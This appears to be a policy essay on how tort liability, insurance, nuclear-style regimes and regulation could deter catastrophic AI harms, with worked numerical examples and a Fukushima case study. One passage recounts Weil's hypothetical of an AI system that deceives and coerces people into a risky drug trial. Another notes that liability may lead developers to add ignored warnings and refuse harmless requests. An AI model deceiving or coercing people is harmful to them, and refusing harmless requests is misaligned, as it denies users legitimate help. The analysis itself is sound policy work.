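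*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a bargain of this kind between one AI provider and several competing firms that use its model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still invests in safety because a safer model commands a higher fee. However, it has to invest before it negotiates and then captures only part of the gain, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. In the grid example, a developer would spend the $30 million if it could capture half of the operator's $80 million saving, but not if it could capture only a quarter. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider more, but they don't reach that outcome by negotiating individually.

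Tsoy also found that making the provider liable changes little, since the fees adjust. This makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad advice about cancelled bookings, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes, which Tsoy deliberately left out of the model. The operator may not be able to judge whether the developer's safeguard has improved, and it will not pay to prevent losses that exceed its own assets. In the pandemic case, the developer has no one to bargain with, because the victims are strangers and the other wrongdoer is a terrorist.

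Regulators could require a minimum level of safety instead. In Tsoy's model, this never reduces total investment in safety, though a strict minimum can drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models one general-purpose developer and the specialists that adapt its technology, found that a weak minimum can reduce investment because the companies' incentives differ. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Both models are theoretical and don't measure what any AI company has spent.

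### Overcaution and withdrawal

Strict liability for the whole loss does not by itself make a developer too cautious. If cutting its failure probability from 0.1 to 0.02 would cost another $30 million but save only $16 million in expected losses, the developer would be right not to spend the money. A developer becomes too cautious when it expects to pay for more harm than it could have prevented. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* warns that joint and several liability may have this effect on parties that contributed only marginally. It reports that economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party can supervise the others, as a main contractor can supervise subcontractors. A developer that sells a model to thousands of operators has little ability to supervise them.

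Vague standards can cause overcaution under negligence too. After spending its $30 million, the developer still faces a $20 million expected loss if a court finds it careless. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of that, it will pay up to $4 million to improve its position in court. Some of that money might make its system safer, but the rest could go on warnings that users ignore and on refusing harmless requests.

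A more serious worry is that developers will abandon hospitals and power grids, where errors can kill many people but good systems save lives. If the operator will pay at most $40 million for the forecasting system, and the public gains another $50 million from fewer ordinary blackouts, the system is worth $90 million to society. With the precaution in place, it costs society $50 million ($30 million in spending and $20 million in expected losses), so society should want it.

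If the developer is liable for the whole loss, it faces the full $50 million in costs but can earn only $40 million, so it withdraws a useful system. Under negligence, it spends $30 million on the precaution, owes nothing further and stays. Under strict liability for a 25 per cent share, it also stays but skips the precaution. The expected loss is then $100 million, more than the system is worth, so keeping the system does net harm.

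Withdrawing a system is sometimes the right result. Without the $50 million public benefit, the same system would be worth less than it costs, but a negligence rule would allow it to stay in use because the victims would bear the $20 million expected loss. The case for lighter liability in hospitals and grids therefore depends on benefits that the developer can't charge for. Where those benefits are real, a government could pay for them directly and leave the liability in place. That would keep the system running without reducing what the developer pays for carelessness, though officials would need a reliable estimate of what the system is worth.

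### What happened when states cut back joint liability

Many American states restricted joint and several liability in the 1980s and 1990s, usually by adopting a hybrid rule with a fault threshold. Carvell and colleagues used death certificates from 1981 to 2004 to see how accidental deaths changed afterwards. They left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. The remaining deaths, from causes such as falls, drownings and fires, fell by 2.8 to 3.4 per cent after a state restricted joint and several liability. The estimates imply that there would have been 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year if every state had done so.

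Deaths fell after reforms that stopped making one defendant pay for everyone's share of the harm, which would be surprising if less liability always meant less care. Carvell and colleagues suggest that a rich defendant who no longer pays for everyone has a reason to bring the other wrongdoers into court, and that people who used to escape notice then become more careful. Several checks support a real effect: deaths did not fall in the two years before a reform, they fell further once it had been in force for more than five years, and there was no similar change in car crashes or overdoses.

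An earlier study by Rubin and Shepherd (2007) found no significant effect. Carvell and colleagues say the results differ mainly because the earlier study included overdoses and did not allow for each state's own trend in deaths. Both corrections are reasonable, but the result is less secure because it depends on them. The reductions were also concentrated among young children and people over 65, with almost no change among adults of working age.

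*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes Iizuka's study of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007, in which preventable complications fell after states restricted joint and several liability. The hospital is usually the defendant with money, so the reforms probably shifted some of the pressure to the doctors treating the patients.

Neither study supports reducing liability in general. In the death-certificate data, another reform, which subtracted a victim's insurance payments from the damages, was followed by about 4.5 per cent more deaths. Iizuka found more complications after states capped punitive damages. The evidence fits the view that liability works best when it falls on the people who can prevent the harm, and that reducing total damages makes accidents more common.

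For AI, the effect of restricting joint and several liability depends on who can prevent the failure. The restriction would shift pressure from a rich developer to hospitals and grid operators. That could save lives if most failures came from staff using a sound system badly, but a hospital can't repair a fault in a model that only its developer can retrain. Falls and surgical complications are also common enough for landlords and doctors to learn from them and from the lawsuits that follow. A developer deciding whether to spend $30 million to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has no such experience to correct its estimates.

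## When the loss is larger than the developer can pay

A court can't collect more from a company than the company has. Suppose the developer in the grid example is worth $300 million and is strictly liable for the whole $1,000 million loss. Its $30 million precaution would cut the chance of the catastrophe from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. That would save society $80 million in expected losses but save the developer only $24 million (0.08 × $300 million), so the developer skips it. Only a developer worth more than $375 million would save more than the precaution costs.

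A company in this position is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell found that a negligence rule can encourage precaution somewhat better than strict liability. Under negligence, the developer again weighs the $30 million cost of the precaution against its entire expected liability, which is now 10 per cent of $300 million. The two sums are equal, so a slightly poorer developer would still skip the precaution.

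A company that is already ruined also has no financial reason to limit further harm, as the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema. This developer would therefore pay nothing to reduce the loss from $1,000 million to $400 million.

Trout credits the economist Randolph Beard with identifying a small effect in the other direction. Victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on prevention, so prevention is a little cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. With a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the discount on $30 million of prevention is $0.6 million.

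### Could the largest developers pay?

In 2025 Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many smaller developers probably could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, and $20 billion is just over 1 per cent of that.

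But a market value is investors' estimate of future profits, and a catastrophe traced to a company's model could destroy those profits just when the victims need the money. The roughly $81 billion that Anthropic sought in its share offering is a better guide to what it could raise in good times. If a court valued each of the 50,000 deaths in the pandemic case at $10 million, the damages would be $500 billion, about six times what Anthropic sought. Real pandemics can cost far more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone.

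Trout doubts that solvency is the industry's main problem, since the heads of OpenAI and xAI would probably act much the same if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. That is plausible for $20 billion, but we can infer little from it about losses in the trillions.

Some disasters would leave no court to hear a claim. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil groups human extinction, the collapse of the legal system and losses too large to insure as "practically non-compensable" harm. If everyone is dead, no one can sue, so even the richest developer would pay nothing. Joint and several liability can't help either, because it only adds other companies' assets to the sum that victims could collect.

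### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers strictly liable and having courts charge them for uninsurable risks before a disaster leaves them unable to pay or leaves no one to collect. When a smaller accident reveals that a system could easily have caused an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Weil would also require insurance and put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

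*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives the example of an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough patients for a risky drug trial. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them are injured and sue. Each plaintiff's punitive damages would be

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected from the defendant's conduct at the time. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is all the compensable harm that the conduct could be expected to cause. EP measures how strongly precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the expected injuries also halves that risk, EP is 1. EA is the average of EP over all compensable harms.

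In the grid example, the $300 million developer could not pay $700 million of the loss, so N is 10 per cent of that, or $70 million. Now suppose the forecasting system fails but the operator's safeguard holds, and the result is a brief power cut that costs $1 million. Without the precaution, this happens with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so CT is $0.4 million. If this is the only kind of near miss, EP/EA is 1 and the punitive damages are $70 million × 1/0.4, or $175 million.

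The developer can pay that. The precaution cuts the chance of a near miss from 40 per cent to 8 per cent, which saves the developer $56 million in expected punitive damages. It would save the developer another $24 million anyway, so it is worth $80 million to the developer, the same as it is worth to society.

The operator contributed to this risk too, since the catastrophe requires both safeguards to fail. The developer's bill depends on how often the operator fails, so a developer that sold to less careful operators would owe more. If both safeguards failed and only a change in the weather saved the city, a court would have to decide how to charge both companies. Weil's formula has no term for dividing a shared risk. Charging each company for only part of the risk would weaken its incentive, for the reason Holmstrom gave. Charging each in full is easier to accept for punitive damages than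 for compensation, because punitive damages don't have to match what the victims lost.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections:

- The scheme has no precedent and might violate the constitutional right to due process.
- Harms that reveal an uninsurable risk may be hard to find.
- Courts' estimates of the risk will be improvised and will vary widely.
- The signal to developers is so indirect that good lawyers may be a safer investment than safety.

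The award in the grid example is 175 times the compensation, which raises a serious constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process.

Weil argues that evaluators can address the estimation problem by testing a model for particular routes to catastrophe. They would estimate how likely the model is to be capable of each route, and how likely it would be to take that route if it were capable. The sum across routes would give a minimum for N, and a jury would choose a figure from the range that experts found reasonable. But that range could be very wide. At $10 million a life, a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion. A one in 10,000 chance is an expected loss of $8 trillion, which no developer could pay.

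The price of each near miss also rises as near misses become rarer. If they were a hundred times rarer in the grid example, the developer would have to pay $17.5 billion for each one and would be judgment-proof again. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that the scheme works badly for disasters that are unlikely to come with any warning. A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without making the disaster less likely. The formula partly discourages this, because reducing CT alone raises the price of each remaining case, but a developer that eliminated near misses would owe no punitive damages.

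### One liable party, as in nuclear law

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a narrower regime, modelled on the one for nuclear power, that would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute could define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the use of a weapon such as a pathogen, or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer's liability for these events would be strict, capped, and exclusive, meaning that victims could sue nobody else. The developer would also have to carry insurance.

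This greatly reduces the work of attribution. Victims would still have to prove that the AI system caused their loss, but nobody would need to decide whether the developer was 10 or 90 per cent at fault, because the developer would pay everything up to the limit. Lawyers would instead argue over what counts as a Critical AI Occurrence. In the heatwave case, the developer would argue that the disaster was a power grid failure in hot weather and did not meet the definition.

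Under exclusive liability, everyone except the developer loses the incentive to take care. The grid operator would owe the families nothing, however careless it had been, and the same is true of the supplier in the pandemic case. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability usually controls only whom victims can sue, so the developer could still seek contributions from the others. That would give the operator some reason to be careful, but it would also bring back the argument over each party's share. The international nuclear conventions are stricter and generally allow such claims only under a written contract or against someone who meant to do harm.

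Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous. This argument fits an AI agent acting alone better than the heatwave case, where correcting the operator's error would have saved more lives than correcting the forecast.

Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a legal limit on liability may help it less than it seems to. Suppose the law capped the $300 million developer's liability at $500 million and required insurance for the full amount. An insurer that charged exactly what it expected to pay would charge $50 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The developer would spend the $30 million on the precaution because doing so would save it $40 million in premiums.

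At 2026 valuations, though, a $20 billion cap would reduce what a company worth more than $1 trillion stands to lose. Trout wanted a cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but for the largest developers, such a cap would now exceed the coverage insurers can supply. By Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital.

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents in layers. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of losses from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear power as the closest model for frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Insurers can inspect a reactor whose design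 they know, but an AI model can acquire a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for.

### When insurance makes companies careful

Insurance helps only if the premium depends on how careful the developer is. If the insurer in the last example charged the same premium either way, the precaution would save the developer nothing, whereas it saves $24 million with no insurance. Early US nuclear policy had this flaw. The government charged plants for its indemnity according to their maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running a safer plant. Private nuclear insurers do better. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs engineers who inspect plants and adjust premiums to what they find.

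In a 2025 article, Trout recommends requiring only a few frontier developers to carry insurance against named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. Insurers could not exclude infrastructure failures or biological weapons, and developers could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the coverage limit, but Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The developers would then need to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could force insurers to pool the risk.

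Members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's disasters, so they have a reason to watch each other. The nuclear industry's safety body once passed ignored warnings to a utility's board and regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's top executives. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea, but this example is real.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, because insurers have struggled to make that distinction in cybersecurity. Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack basic safeguards, and that even crudely set premiums would discourage reckless expansion. Neither measure would reward a developer for a precaution that only its own engineers understand.

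Insurers also rely on most customers not suffering a loss at the same time. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the hardest new problem is the failure of one widely used model, which could lead many customers to claim at once. Three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

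### Paying without finding a cause

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests a government programme, which developers would have to join, for losses too large for any insurer to cover. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts that rewards honest answers. If the experts thought a run had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. Nobody would have to trace the cause of a disaster, because developers would pay for the risk before any harm occurred. For extinction, the programme would be a tax rather than insurance, since the government could not pay out either. The programme's weakness is that honest experts can still be badly wrong, and a precaution lowers the fee only if the experts learn of it and believe it works.

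A compensation fund collects money from an industry or from taxpayers and uses it to pay victims after a disaster. Families in the pandemic case would not have to prove that the attacker needed the model's help. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, discusses vaccine-injury programmes and nuclear schemes as precedents and sees a similar advantage in insurance, which can pay victims without settling who was at fault. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would also draw on environmental and vaccine precedents, partly because the law has no settled way to divide responsibility among the many people who build an AI system.

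But if a fund replaced lawsuits and charged every developer a fixed levy, no contributor would save anything by being careful. Trout therefore considers national funds worse for safety than any other form of insurance unless strict regulation accompanies them, and cites the American oil-spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel. That fund can also recover its costs from the company that spilled the oil. An AI fund with the same power could pay families quickly and then argue with the companies about how much each owes, though it would recover little from a bankrupt one. Tran also questions the use of public money, which is easier to justify for vaccines than for a private technology with less clear public benefits.

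### War and natural disasters

Many compound catastrophes would fall outside these arrangements because insurers and nuclear legislation make exceptions for the other contributing causes. Trout thinks AI developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. The older nuclear conventions exempt the operator from liability for damage caused by armed conflict or an exceptionally grave natural disaster. Later revisions dropped the natural-disaster exemption but kept the one for war.

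An insurance exclusion can defeat a claim even when the AI system also caused the loss. Under the rule English courts take from *Wayne Tank v Employers Liability* (1973), an insurer need not pay if two causes were about equally effective and the policy excludes one of them. A cause that the policy merely fails to mention doesn't have this effect.

Insurers and their customers also disagree about what counts as war. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that a war exclusion did not cover NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that the US government blamed on Russia's military, so the drug company Merck could claim its losses. By then the insurance market Lloyd's of London had begun requiring cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, which are the attacks most likely to form part of a compound catastrophe.

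An exception for war weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions more if it is in the law than if it is only in the insurance policy. Suppose half of the grid catastrophes would happen during a war, and the developer again has $500 million of insurance. If only the policy excludes war, the precaution saves the developer $20 million in premiums, plus $12 million because its own assets are at stake in wartime, so it still spends the $30 million. If the law also exempts it from liability in wartime, it saves only the $20 million and skips the precaution. Developers of grid software would then have less reason to prepare for war, when the software might be needed most.

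A better exception would cover only the harm that the war or the weather would have caused without the AI failure. In the heatwave case, the developer's insurer would be responsible for the 200 deaths that a correct forecast would have prevented and not for the other 100. Experts would have to estimate that difference, but the but-for test requires this anyway.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Under Japanese law, a nuclear operator is strictly and exclusively liable, without a cap, unless the damage came from an exceptionally grave natural disaster or an insurrection. The government did not exempt TEPCO, even though the tsunami was among the worst in the country's history, so TEPCO had to compensate the victims. Japanese courts dismissed a suit against the companies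 that built the reactors, including General Electric, because the law made TEPCO alone liable.

TEPCO had unlimited liability but not enough money to pay, so the state advanced it funds. Japan's Board of Audit estimated in November 2026 that the state would recover the money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and about 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stayed where it was, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

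The victims also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO prepare, but that claim failed on the but-for test. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay damages to 103 people in September 2026 but cleared the state. The court followed a 2022 Supreme Court ruling and found a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened even if the state had made TEPCO prepare.

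TEPCO's shareholders tried to make its former leaders pay the company back. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022), which was more than they could have paid. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the order, finding that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami, despite a government earthquake assessment from 2002 (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to TerraDaily. Three months before the High Court's decision, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former executives in the criminal case (CNIC, *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*).

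The tsunami was not exceptional enough to excuse the company, but the court found it too unexpected to hold the directors liable. These positions are consistent because the company's liability was strict, while the directors' liability depended on what they could have foreseen. The result still leaves a gap in deterrence, because the people who decided how much to spend on tsunami defences kept their money while shareholders and the state bore most of the cost. An AI developer's executives could likewise keep their money after a catastrophe that bankrupted their company.

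### Rules that apply before the harm

A regulator could require the $30 million precaution. This would bind a developer worth $300 million as firmly as one worth a trillion, and wouldn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about the risks and how to reduce them. Frontier AI meets both sets of conditions.

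Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A regulator can require only the precautions it knows about, but a developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to look for better ones. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing has little reason to insure.

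Weil's argument is strong for accidents that a developer can pay for, and near-miss damages could extend it to somewhat larger ones. It is weak for a disaster that comes without warning and destroys the company or the courts. The transparency laws in California and New York add little protection against such a disaster, because they mostly require developers to publish and follow safety plans of their own design. A legislature would have to set requirements or fees that apply before a developer trains or releases the model. It could also keep liability in force, so that a developer that knows of a danger the regulator has missed still has a reason to fix it.
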